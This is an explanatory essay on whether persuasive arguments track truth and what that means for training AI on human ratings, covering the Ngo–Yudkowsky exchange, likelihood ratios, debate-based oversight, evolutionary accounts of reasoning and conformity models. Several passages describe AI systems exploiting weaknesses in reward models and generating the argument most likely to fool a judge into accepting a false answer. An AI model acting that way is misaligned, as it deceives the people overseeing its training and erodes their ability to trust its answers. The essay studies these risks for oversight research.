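# Do the arguments that persuade people track the truth, and can human judgement train AI?

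## What it means for persuasion to track truth

Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how closely the arguments people find convincing track the truth. The question has recently become practical because AI companies train their models partly on human ratings of the models' answers, which rewards whatever convinces the raters.

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2021) wrote that he was fairly persuaded by a claim of the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier. In his summary, the claim was that explicit reasoning evolved in humans mainly to win arguments, not to find out about the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in the comments that this was "obviously false". He wrote that if arguments only pushed other people around, and drift or conformity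 had settled which ones succeeded, there would be no reason for "the kind of arguments humans can be swayed by" to be any good for building a spaceship. Ngo agreed with this point and replied that, in his view, reasoning evolved from a contest in which speakers try to convince and listeners try to tell the more correct arguments from the less correct.

Spaceflight is a good test of whether persuasion tracks truth. To build a spaceship, thousands of engineers have to accept calculations they haven't done themselves, and rockets built on bad calculations tend to fail. Since spaceships do fly, what persuades people can't be wholly unrelated to what is true, at least among engineers who see whether the rocket works. This is a fairly weak conclusion, because it leaves open how strong the connection is and what it would take to break it.

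An argument's *persuasiveness* is how far it moves a listener towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. A listener's judgement is *truth-tracking* if the listener tends to accept true claims and reject false ones. The *truth advantage* is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true claim than for a false one.

A person can be right most of the time without tracking the truth. Someone who believes everything she hears, and lives among honest and well-informed people, will have mostly true beliefs even though she can't tell truth from falsehood. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a hypothetical scheme for supervising AI. An AI chooses which answer to argue for, and the judge (the person or model that hears the arguments and decides) always believes it. On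 a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge under OpenTrust would have been right just as often without providing any supervision.

### What being persuaded is worth as evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener accepts 80% of the true claims that people argue for in front of her and 60% of the false ones. If someone persuades her of a claim, how much more confident should anyone be that it is true?

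Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer most simply in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(she accepts it, if true) / P(she accepts it, if false)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which here is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. If the claim started out as likely to be true as false, its odds rise from 1:1 to 1.33:1, and its probability from 50% to 57%. So agreement from a listener who accepts four in five true claims adds seven percentage points. A claim that started at 10% would rise to 13%.

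The listener's rejections are stronger evidence than her acceptances. She rejects 20% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so her rejection lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 33%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on the gap in percentage points. A more stubborn listener, who accepts 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones, has the same 20-point gap, but she is three times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, so her acceptance raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

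The ratio can also fall below 1. Suppose the intuitive answer to each question is wrong, and the listener accepts 60% of the true claims and 75% of the false ones. The ratio is then 0.8, and her accepting a claim lowers the probability that it is true from 50% to 44%. Anyone who knew this about her should treat her being convinced as a mild reason to doubt the claim. She might not notice the problem, since being convinced of a false claim can feel the same as being convinced of a true one.

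Adding more listeners strengthens the evidence for or against a claim, depending on whether each listener's likelihood ratio is above or below 1. If ten people judge a claim independently and all accept it, their ratios multiply. Starting from even odds, the chance that the claim is true becomes 95% if each ratio is 1.33, and 10% if each is 0.8. In practice, listeners' errors are rarely independent, and ten people who fall for the same argument for the same reason provide closer to one listener's worth of evidence than ten.

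Measured results fall on both sides of the first illustration. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned persuaders an answer to a question about physics, probability, logic or general knowledge. In the trials relevant here, the assigned answer was the opposite of the participant's first answer and was true about half the time. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 33% when it was false, a ratio of about 2. An AI persuader in the same experiment succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a ratio of 1.24, though that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, on the questions participants had been least sure about, the AI succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a ratio of 0.93. That difference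 is small enough to be chance, so it is safer to read the result as no advantage for true answers than as an advantage for false ones.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the same two numbers, 0.8 and 0.6, to illustrate a measure of the speaker's incentive, which they call the "agent score difference". It is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio above. If an AI's score depends on how far the judge believes it, the measure is how much better the AI scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. When the ratio is 1, the AI gains nothing by being honest, and when it is below 1, honesty lowers its score.

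With the ratio in hand, it becomes easier to see that people who argue over whether persuasion tracks truth are often answering different questions.

One question is whether listeners do better than chance at judging the claims people ordinarily make to them. That only requires a ratio above 1, and the spaceship example suggests that the ratio is well above 1 for some subjects.

Listeners may find it harder to beat chance when the persuader is skilled. Skill tends to raise acceptance of true and false claims alike, and acceptance can't go higher than 100%. If a persuader wins 95% of the time with the truth and 90% of the time with a falsehood, the ratio of true to false claims accepted is only 1.06, even though nothing about the listener has changed. The human and AI figures from Jones and colleagues fit this pattern, although the difference between the two truth advantages was not statistically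 significant.

A harder question is whether listeners still beat chance when some process has selected what they hear *because* it pleases them. A listener might accept every true claim and only one false claim in a hundred. On claims drawn at random, she is 100 times as likely to accept a true one as a false one. But if a machine writes a thousand different arguments for false answers and shows her only the one she would find most convincing, that argument will almost certainly fool her, because about ten of the thousand would. Her record on random claims was accurate, but it doesn't protect her from this selection. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others, and training an AI on human approval raises the last one.

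### Where persuasion enters the training of AI

The training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, and it has three steps.

In the first step, people see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is always good to check the latest sources. The preferred answer was the second, which was also correct.

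In the second step, developers train a *reward model*, a model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. It gives each answer a numerical score r, and the usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

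In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better.

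Persuasion comes in at the first step. The South African comparison doesn't show why the participant chose as they did. They may have known that Ramaphosa was president, or they may have liked the longer and more careful answer and would have liked it just as well with the wrong name in it. The reward model learns from the choice either way, and the third step then trains the language model to produce more of the kind of answer that the reward model has learned to score highly.

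An example, again with invented numbers, shows how a real truth advantage can be outweighed during training. Suppose people prefer a correct answer to a well-argued wrong one four times in seven, or 57% of the time. That gives the correct answer a lead of 0.29 on the reward model's scale. If a warmer tone adds 0.5 on the same scale, a warm wrong answer outscores a plain correct one, and training will favour it. The people comparing the answers do track the truth in this example, but less strongly than they respond to tone.

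Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues simplify the arrangement further in their benchmark, where they model RLHF with a set-up they call "Propaganda". An AI makes a single argument for one answer, nobody replies, and the AI's reward is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer.

### Why developers want human judgement where there is no answer key

For many tasks, developers no longer need people to judge a model's answers. If a problem has an answer key, or if a program can run the code or check the proof, training can use a *verifiable reward*, a signal produced by that automatic check. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a larger set of training methods, with verifiable rewards as the newest addition. But verifiable rewards work only where somebody can build the check, and Liu and colleagues point out that even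 then they usually measure quality narrowly, leaving out things like helpfulness, safety and tone. For everything else, Lambert explains, nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use people's preferences as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something they can't measure directly.

Some questions without an answer key are matters of taste. If people prefer a friendlier tone, their preference is most of what makes it the right tone, so what persuades them doesn't differ from what is true. But people also ask AI systems whether a legal strategy will hold up, what caused a war, or whether a research plan is sound. Some answers to those questions are better than others regardless of who finds them convincing, and a rating is only a guess at which ones are better.

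Developers can train AI without human judges on questions that have an answer key, so they need judges only for questions where nobody can check how often the judges are right. Experiments on the truth advantage need known answers to score participants, so they mostly measure human judgement on questions where training could have managed without it. Everyday use doesn't fill this gap either. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly consult AI about things they don't already know, and that the facts that would correct them may arrive late, be hard to separate from other causes, or never arrive. Applying results from questions with known answers to questions without them requires some theory of *why* listeners are reliable, when they are.

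There are five such views. One, which lies behind Yudkowsky's remark about spaceships, is that natural selection made listeners sensitive to truth, because being swayed by a new kind of good argument had to benefit the listener before anyone could gain by making such arguments. A more cynical view is that what persuades people depends mostly on conformity, chance copying and self-interest, and little on truth. Others think listeners' reliability depends on the question, and that they are reliable when someone with the right answer can show them it is right. Yudkowsky argued later in the same comment thread that listeners are reliable only up to a certain pressure, which an AI that searches hard enough for highly rated sentences will exceed. Ngo defended the hope that an opponent can make listeners reliable, since a person who would never have found the flaw in an argument may still recognise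 it when a rival AI points it out.

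## The view that selection made listeners sensitive to truth

Yudkowsky's remark about spaceships came at the end of a longer argument about evolution. He thinks the ability to recognise a good argument had to evolve before the ability to come up with one in order to get one's way, and that recognition had to give people an advantage before anyone could exploit it.

For simplicity, he supposes that arguments come in types of increasing sophistication, numbered from 0 to N. For each type, a gene variant makes people find arguments of that type convincing, and everyone has all of these variants. Then a mutation gives one person a new variant, and she becomes the first to find arguments of type N+1 convincing.

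In a hypothetical band of hunters, everyone accepts "I saw the herd in the valley" as a reason to go there, but nobody is yet persuaded by "if the herd had gone into the valley there would be tracks, and there are no tracks". The first hunter to find the second argument persuasive can't win a dispute with it, because it doesn't persuade anyone else. She may even get worse at disputes, because people judge what will convince others partly by what would convince themselves, and her own reactions are no longer a good guide to theirs. But she can use the argument to avoid a wasted trip.

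So, luck aside, the new variant spreads only if it benefits its carriers in some way other than winning arguments. Once it is common, speakers benefit from searching for type N+1 arguments that support whatever they want. Yudkowsky points out that the order stays the same even if the ability to search comes with the ability to recognise, since the first carrier still has nobody to persuade with such arguments. The reasoning applies at every step from the simplest arguments upwards, so the wish to win can't explain why people came to find good arguments convincing.

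Yudkowsky admits that real genetics is messier than this. One complication is that about half of the first carrier's children would inherit the variant, and she could argue with them. But she would probably gain little from out-arguing her own children compared with finding the herd. People can also learn to appreciate new kinds of argument without new genes, as when they study statistics. Understanding still largely comes before persuasion in that case, since the first person to see why a large sample is better than a small one can't have won many disputes with that argument.

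The argument establishes that recognition must have been advantageous in some other way, but not that the advantage came from leading people to the truth. It did for the hunters, but being easy to convince might also have helped someone by making them a more agreeable companion. Yudkowsky's spaceship example is meant to close this gap, since arbitrary standards of argument wouldn't help anyone build one.

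One could reply that engineers test things as well as argue about them. Ngo himself wrote, in the post that started the exchange, that people tried for thousands of years to make progress by debate and gained little knowledge outside mathematics. The scientific and industrial revolutions came soon after they began to rely on empirical predictions as well. On this account, engineers learned much of what they needed to build spaceships from the ones that blew up. But an explosion improves the next rocket only if engineers accept it as a reason to change the design, and people with arbitrary standards of argument might blame the colour of the paint instead. The spaceship therefore shows that people respond to arguments that appeal to a test, but it is less clear how well they judge arguments when there is no test.

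### Why listening has to pay

The theory Ngo summarised gives more weight to the listener's side of the exchange than his summary suggested. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments that others produce. By a "function" they mean an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. They argue against the traditional view that reasoning exists mainly to improve a person's own beliefs and decisions.

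They start from the idea that communication has to benefit both sides, since otherwise senders would stop sending or receivers would stop receiving. A few messages prove themselves, such as "I am not mute" spoken aloud. Most don't, and speakers can often gain by misleading people. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) say that listeners hope for true and relevant information, while speakers want to affect listeners in some way and do best by saying whatever will have that effect, true or false.

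They conclude that people must have evolved *epistemic vigilance*, a set of checks that include whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning and whether the message fits what the listener already believes. Arguments are useful when a speaker would otherwise fail both checks. A speaker with a surprising claim and no authority can start from premises the listener already accepts and show her that accepting the conclusion is more consistent with them than rejecting it. She doesn't have to trust the speaker, because she can judge the steps for herself.

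Sperber and colleagues make this case in words, but a little arithmetic shows what it requires. Suppose a share q of speakers are honest and tell the truth, and the rest tell falsehoods. A listener gains b when she accepts a truth and loses c when she accepts a falsehood. She accepts a share h of the truths she hears and a share f of the falsehoods. Listening pays, on average, if

qhb > (1 − q)fc

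or, rearranged,

h / f > (1 − q)c / (qb)

The left-hand side of the second line is the likelihood ratio from the previous section. If half of speakers are honest, and the listener gains 1 from a true belief and loses 3 from a false one, then h must be more than three times f for the listener to gain on average. The listener who accepted 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones would lose 0.5 per message on average, and would do better to ignore everyone. The stubborn listener, who accepted 30% and 10%, would break even.

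Listening can also benefit someone who can't tell truth from falsehood at all, as long as enough speakers are honest. With the same gains and losses, a person who believes everything benefits overall if more than 75% of speakers tell the truth. The survival of human communication therefore doesn't by itself prove that listeners are any good at judging what they hear. The natural objection is that this wouldn't last, because lying is easy where everyone believes everything, and liars would multiply until listening was no longer worthwhile. Sperber and colleagues compare the situation to walking through a crowd, where people trust each other not to collide only because everyone is watching everyone else a little.

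A more serious limit is that f depends on the speakers as well as on the listener. Suppose a listener accepts 60% of the truths her neighbours tell her and 10% of their lies. Her ratio is 6, twice what she needs. Then a much better liar moves in, and she accepts 40% of his lies. Her ratio for him is 1.5, so if he lies half the time, she loses by listening to him. Selection could adjust listeners' standards only to the speakers their ancestors met.

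### How well listeners check

Mercier and Sperber review evidence that people are good at evaluating arguments when they have a reason to be. In a study by Petty and Cacioppo (1979), students heard arguments for introducing a compulsory exam in the final year of university. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed one. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's opinion that undergraduates should have to take the exam because graduate students do. The strong arguments had much more influence than the weak ones on students whom the exam would affect.

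The study showed that the students and the experimenters largely agreed on which arguments were strong. But there is no established correct answer to whether to introduce an exam, so their agreement doesn't show that true conclusions had an advantage.

Tests of formal logic do have right answers, and people do worse on them. In one test, people are told that a card with a vowel on it must also have an even number, and that a particular card has no even number. About 40% fail to conclude that the card has no vowel. The hunter's argument about tracks has the same form. Mercier and Sperber blame the setting, in which nobody is trying to convince the participants of anything. They cite research in which people make the same inference easily when evaluating what somebody has told them.

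Other psychologists have doubted that people check what they hear unless something prompts them to. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave participants invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed them at first and the distraction had kept them from correcting the belief. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants did not automatically accept them.

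This preserves the claim that listeners are vigilant, but limits where it applies. If checking takes effort and people make that effort only where a mistake would matter to them, they may accept many falsehoods about things that don't affect them.

Ngo's clarification brought his view close to Mercier and Sperber's. He edited his post to quote their statement that reason also helps people "evaluate the justifications and arguments that others address to us". He and Yudkowsky agree that listeners' standards aren't arbitrary, and both describe a contest in which persuaders and listeners adapt to each other. They disagree about where the standards came from. Ngo thinks the contest itself produced them, while Yudkowsky's argument requires each new standard to have helped listeners before any persuader could use it, as the hunter's standard did when it saved her a trip.

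These accounts are compatible up to a point, because the N+1 argument rules out the speaker's gain from winning a debate as the original cause, but not the listener's gain from seeing through a bad argument. However, the accounts suggest that people will be reliable in different areas. If the standards came from solving practical problems, people should judge best on subjects where mistakes had quick consequences, whereas if they came from listening to others, people should be best at resisting the tricks that speakers commonly tried.

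### Debate as an asymmetric weapon

If listeners have adapted in either way, having the truth on one's side should help somewhat in an argument. This idea is much older than the theory of evolution. Aristotle wrote in the *Rhetoric* that what is true and just is naturally stronger than its opposite, so speakers who lose with truth on their side have only themselves to blame. John Stuart Mill was more cautious. In *On Liberty* (1859) he called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood. He thought truth's real advantage was that people would keep rediscovering it until one of the rediscoveries came at a favourable time. Mill's version requires only that the evidence for the truth stays available, not that listeners prefer the truth when they first hear it.

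The blogger Scott Alexander gave a modern version of this view in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He called reasoned debate an "asymmetric weapon", meaning one that is stronger in the hands of "the good guys". Violence is symmetric, because both sides' punches hurt equally. Moving documentaries are also symmetric, because a public health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos. In the terms of the previous section, a symmetric weapon has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an asymmetric one that favours the truth has a ratio above 1.

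Alexander makes the claim only for ideal conditions, in which everyone is "charitable and intelligent and wise", and he allows that these may never occur. He also lists minimum standards for a productive debate. Two people with opposing views have to talk to each other willingly, respect each other and accept that they might be wrong. They should agree on what they are debating and stick to it, with no audience keeping score. Even then, he expects people to change their minds slowly and in small steps. He calls truth "a weak signal" and hopes that many trustworthy people can pick it up by pooling their judgements.

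As with the ten listeners in the previous section, pooling helps only if people's errors are largely independent and each person does better than chance. In the short reference entry *Asymmetric Weapons*, Yoav Ravid notes Davis Kingsley's related warning that some asymmetric weapons favour the bad guys.

The evidence in Alexander's essay is ambiguous and mostly anecdotal. He had once published a case against voting for Donald Trump, and several Trump supporters told him that it had shifted their views somewhat but hadn't changed their votes. Other readers replied with arguments for Trump, and two people who had been leaning towards Hillary Clinton said they felt uncomfortably close to being convinced. These responses show that arguments can move people on both sides, but not that people move further when the arguments are right.

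### Whether selection rewards truth or only usefulness

The evolutionary argument goes from what was useful to what is true, but even in the simple model of listening, the more useful way to judge messages can be less accurate. In the earlier example, half of speakers are honest, and a listener gains 1 from a true belief and loses 3 from a false one. A listener who accepts 90% of truths and 20% of falsehoods judges correctly 85% of the time and gains 0.15 per message. One who accepts only 50% of truths and 2% of falsehoods judges correctly 74% of the time but gains 0.22. Selection would favour the second listener, who makes more mistakes, because her mistakes do less harm. Her acceptance of a message is also better evidence that it is true, since she is 25 times as likely to accept a truth as a falsehood, compared with 4.5 times for the first listener. Where false beliefs do little harm and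 missing truths does a lot, selection would favour gullibility instead.

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga takes the point much further. He argues that natural selection acts on beliefs only through their effects on behaviour. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who runs away from a tiger. Paul might run because he believes the tiger is dangerous and wants to live, or because he thinks it is a friendly cat, wants to pet it, and believes that running away is the best way to do so. He survives either way. Since many combinations of false beliefs and odd desires would produce the same useful behaviour, Plantinga concludes that unguided evolution gives people little reason to expect their beliefs to be mostly true. He aims to show that anyone who believes in evolution but not in God has a reason to distrust all of their beliefs, including those two.

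Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, reply that which belief a brain state is depends largely on the behaviour it causes. A brain state is the belief that a snake is dangerous largely because it makes someone who doesn't want to be bitten keep away. They compare this to the keys of a calculator. If somebody swaps the printed labels on the 3 and the 4, the key marked "4" still enters a 3, because its meaning comes from how it connects to the rest of the machine. They accept that many organisms survive without beliefs, just as many survive without wings. But they argue that once an animal uses beliefs to guide its behaviour, inaccurate ones can kill it, as bad wings can kill a bird.

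Paul's case looks less troubling when he faces other situations. If he thinks that running away is the way to pet an animal, he will never tame a dog. To keep him alive and well fed, evolution would have to pair his false beliefs with a suitable odd desire in each situation, whereas true beliefs and ordinary desires work in all of them.

A mathematical dispute about perception raises much the same issue. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), by Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues, proves that a strategy of estimating the true state of the world before acting does consistently worse than one that simply seeks the highest expected payoff. For example, an animal might need water with a moderate amount of salt but have only two sensations. If they correspond to "less salt" and "more salt", each covers some good water and some bad. The animal does better if they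 correspond to "good" and "bad", although "bad" then includes both water with far too little salt and water with far too much.

In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves that this result depends on the animal having only one task. Suppose the animal also uses the same sensations to decide whether to look for a salt lick or fresh water. In Dalla Riva's model, the loss from lumping two states together depends on the squared difference between their values, averaged over all tasks. Too little salt and too much are equally bad when the animal is deciding whether to drink, so the difference for that task is 0. If their values are +1 and −1 when it is deciding what to look for, the squared difference is 4. If that second task comes up one time in ten, the average is 0.4. Because this is above zero, an animal that can have a third sensation should use it to tell the two states apart.

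As tasks become more varied, the number of distinctions worth making can grow but never shrinks. Dalla Riva adds that Berke and colleagues (2022) had already found in simulations that accurate perception did best when organisms had many tasks. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, reach a similar conclusion about changing environments, where information that seems useless raises fitness up to a point.

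In Dalla Riva's model, selection favours perception that is accurate about the differences that matter to some task. Perception can lose the other differences without any disadvantage. The theorems are about perception, but if something similar holds for listening, people should be better at judging claims about food, danger and their neighbours than claims about monetary policy, because our ancestors' survival didn't depend on judging arguments about interest rates.

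The philosophers come close to agreeing on this. Plantinga allows that if useful behaviour did require mostly true beliefs, that requirement would cover beliefs connected with survival, but not philosophy or highly abstract science. Boudry and Vlerick think that true beliefs usually help survival, but say that minds accurate in familiar environments can make mistakes in new ones. They don't conclude that science is untrustworthy, because they think people can have good grounds for a scientific belief even if their evolved faculties aren't completely reliable.

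### Logic, and the possibility of a by-product

If selection rewarded good judgement only about ancestral problems, such as food and neighbours, it is puzzling that the same standards of argument work for orbital mechanics. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Joshua Schechter (2013) offers an explanation for one part of reasoning, deduction.

He first asks what use deduction could have been, since a valid conclusion adds no information to the premises. He answers that it puts information into a form people can act on. Someone who knows that a predator is in one of two groves, and then learns that it isn't in the far one, has to infer that it is in the near one before she knows which grove to avoid. Deduction is slow, but he suggests it would have been valuable for long-term planning, where mistakes have serious consequences and there is time to think.

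Selection would then have favoured rules that worked for a limited range of practical subjects and were easy for the brain to store and use. Schechter argues that the simplest such rules work for every subject. The rule "if p then q; p; therefore q" works as well for planets as for predators. A rule that worked only for predators would need an extra condition, which would make it more complicated and no more useful. Schechter therefore calls people's reliability about logic in general "a byproduct of a byproduct". The first by-product is deduction that works for any subject, and the second is true beliefs about logic itself.

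Schechter claims only to show that such an explanation is possible. The explanation also covers just part of what listeners do. Valid reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, so listeners must judge the premises too. That means weighing evidence and deciding whom to trust, and unlike deduction, those tasks have no simple rule that works everywhere.

His account does help with a possibility that the N+1 argument leaves open. Yudkowsky assumes that the ability to recognise a new type of argument spread because it was useful, but it could have been a side effect of another useful trait. Suppose a mutation improved people's memory and spread because it helped them find their way home. Better memory would also let them follow longer arguments, so they might have begun to find such arguments convincing even if this brought them no benefit.

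A by-product of this kind can still be sensitive to truth. Schechter argues that his explanation is satisfying because general reliability is closely tied to the limited reliability that selection favoured, whereas it would be a strange accident if selection for large ears had made people reliable. Some of what convinces people may have an origin with no such tie. If minds that store information efficiently also find short, familiar statements easier to accept, a slogan will be somewhat more persuasive for being short and familiar, whether or not it is true. People build spaceships that work, so not everything that convinces them can be like that, but a listener's grasp of the argument about tracks and her weakness for slogans could have different origins.

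## The view that conformity, drift and interest decide what persuades

Evolution can't have settled everything that convinces people, because standards of argument differ between societies and between professions. A lawyer may find a precedent from 1890 decisive, while an engineer would rather see a test result. They learned these standards from teachers and colleagues, and people can keep teaching a standard whether or not it leads to true conclusions.

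In the extreme form of this view, which Yudkowsky described only to reject it, copying and chance alone determine which arguments succeed. Anthropologists who study how beliefs spread defend a more moderate view. They accept that people judge what they hear, but think people also copy a great deal, and that copying can keep a bad standard in place for centuries.

### Copying the majority

*Conformist transmission* is a tendency to adopt the most common belief or practice more often than its frequency alone would predict. If 60% of a village consults an oracle, a newcomer who copies somebody at random has a 60% chance of consulting it too, and a conformist has a higher chance. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* points out that even weak conformity eventually takes the village to 100%, while random copying leaves it at 60% on average.

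Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built the standard model of conformity in 1985, and *Model 5*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on cultural evolution, derives it step by step. Each newcomer meets three randomly chosen people. If all three do the same thing, she does it too. If they split two to one, the probability that she follows the majority is 2/3 + D/3. D measures the strength of conformity, from 0 (she copies at random) to 1 (she always follows the majority).

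Let p be the share of people who use some form of argument. All three of the people she meets use it with probability p³, exactly two with probability 3p²(1−p), and exactly one with probability 3p(1−p)². Multiplying each of these by her chance of adopting the form, and adding them up, gives the share in the next round:

p' = p³ + 3p²(1−p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1−p)²(1/3 − D/3)

which simplifies to

p' = p + Dp(1−p)(2p−1)

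The last bracket is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. In this model, a form of argument therefore spreads to everyone if more than half of people use it and dies out if fewer than half do, however good or bad it is.

People presumably do respond to quality to some extent. As an illustration, suppose one form of argument is sounder than its rival, and that this gives it an advantage s:

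p' = p + p(1−p)[s + D(2p−1)]

The sounder form gains users only when the square bracket is positive, that is, when p is above 1/2 − s/(2D). With s = 0.1 and D = 0.3, that threshold is one third. If 40% of people use the sounder form at the start, its share passes 90% in the eighteenth round. If 30% use it, its share falls below 10% in the twenty-first. It dies out even though everyone is somewhat drawn to it, because too few people used it at the start. To spread from a few users, it would need an advantage at least as large as D.

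Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, used an equation of the same form to model the spread of new practices. More than 3,000 studies had tracked such practices, and the share of adopters usually followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Hybrid maize took nine years to reach 20% of the farmers in two Iowa communities, then only six more to reach 99%. In Henrich's model of farmers who each test the seed for themselves, adoption is fastest at the start, when the most farmers have yet to switch. He concluded that the Iowa farmers were mostly copying each other.

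He also cites a common finding that a new practice keeps spreading by itself once 20% to 30% of potential adopters have taken it up. In the illustration above, a threshold in that range would mean s was 40% to 60% as large as D.

However, the S-shaped curve is weaker evidence for conformity than for copying in general. Henrich gets the same shape from people who copy whatever appeals to them, with no preference for the majority. He needs conformity only to explain especially slow starts. People can also copy things for good reasons. Hybrid maize did grow better, so the farmers ended up with the right seed.

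The same model shows how conformity can spread the truth. Suppose people first judge a question independently and 60% get it right. If they then follow the majority of three with D = 1, the share who are right rises to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90% over four rounds. If only 40% are right at first, the share falls to 10%. Conformity therefore strengthens the initial majority, whether it is right or wrong. Henrich suggests that people use a practice's popularity as an indirect sign of its worth. This works as long as the first majority came from people who had looked into the question. If they all repeated the same teacher, their agreement adds little to what the teacher knew.

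### Copying by chance

*Drift* is random change in how common each variant is when people copy one another without favouring any variant. In *Model 1* of Mesoudi's tutorial, every member of a new generation copies a random member of the last one. Some people get more imitators than others by chance, so the variants' shares change. If half of a population of 100 uses a form of argument, the share typically moves by about five percentage points in a generation. In a population of 10,000, it moves by about half a point. Eventually one variant takes over completely, and each variant's chance of doing so equals its starting share. *Multiple traits models*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows the same process with many variants at once in a simulated population of 100.

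Drift matters most in small groups and for new arguments that only one person has thought of. Suppose that, in a large population without conformity, someone invents a form of argument with an advantage of s = 0.1. A standard approximation from population genetics gives it about an 18% chance of catching on. Otherwise it disappears early because too few people happen to copy its first users. If ten people invent it independently, the chance that it catches on at least once is about 86%, which supports Mill's hope that truth would survive by rediscovery.

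If conformity were stronger than a sound argument's advantage, the argument would not spread from a few inventors in a large population, because they would always be far below the threshold. In a group of ten, though, four users are more than a third, and luck alone might produce them. Drift can therefore help a sound argument get started in a small group.

Drift is a good explanation of things like baby names, where one choice is about as useful as another, but a less convincing one of standards of argument in engineering. If those standards had drifted, separate societies would have ended up with different ones. Engineers in India, China and the United States accept the same calculations, though this may be partly because they learned from much the same textbooks.

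### Why divination lasted

Divination, the use of supernatural means to discover hidden facts, is a well-documented example of a bad standard that has lasted. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, note that most, perhaps all, societies have practised it. Many anthropologists have explained it as a way to claim power, reduce anxiety or settle disputes. Hong and Henrich think its users mainly want accurate information, because those users take trouble to check it.

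Among the Yi of Sichuan, for example, a diviner stirs egg yolk into water and reads the bubbles to decide which animal a sick person should sacrifice. A doubtful client then visits a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks to see whether the proposed sacrifice will work. In interviews with 76 Yi and Wa villagers, 96% said that some diviners were better than others. When Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic worked, the average answer was 64% of the time, and only 9% said never.

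These villagers are vigilant, at least towards people. In *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination* (2025), Hong and Henrich describe clients who are sceptical and diviners who try hard to look honest. But when a prediction fails, people tend to blame the diviner's skill or a mistake in the ritual, and seldom doubt the method itself.

Hong and Henrich simulated how sensible people could go on overrating a useless method, even as each generation revised its beliefs in light of new evidence. The method gave a good result 10% of the time. People's average estimate of that rate settled at 11% when they began with only a weak expectation that the method would work, but at 34% when each generation began with a strong one.

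Unreported failures made the estimates worse. For example, a diviner who guesses the sex of unborn children will be right about half the time. If people keep quiet about 60% of the wrong guesses, others will hear of 50 successes for every 20 failures and think the diviner is right 71% of the time.

People can also misread each other's behaviour. If a cure is worth ten times what the diviner charges, paying is reasonable whenever the chance of success is above 10%. Neighbours who see a respected villager pay may think she is confident the diviner can help when she is only desperate, and become more confident themselves.

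Those who believe that listeners track truth can reply that divination was shielded from tests. Many illnesses get better without treatment, so a sacrifice often seems to work, and nobody compared people who sacrificed a chicken with people who didn't. A rocket's failure is much harder to overlook. The simulated villagers weren't indifferent to truth either, since they went wrong while learning from evidence in a reasonable way. And when real villagers gained access to hospitals, many came to prefer modern medicine because they could see that it worked. Divination is good evidence that a community can be wrong for a very long time about something it cares about, but only where the evidence people see is noisy and one-sided.

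### When the better argument is wrong

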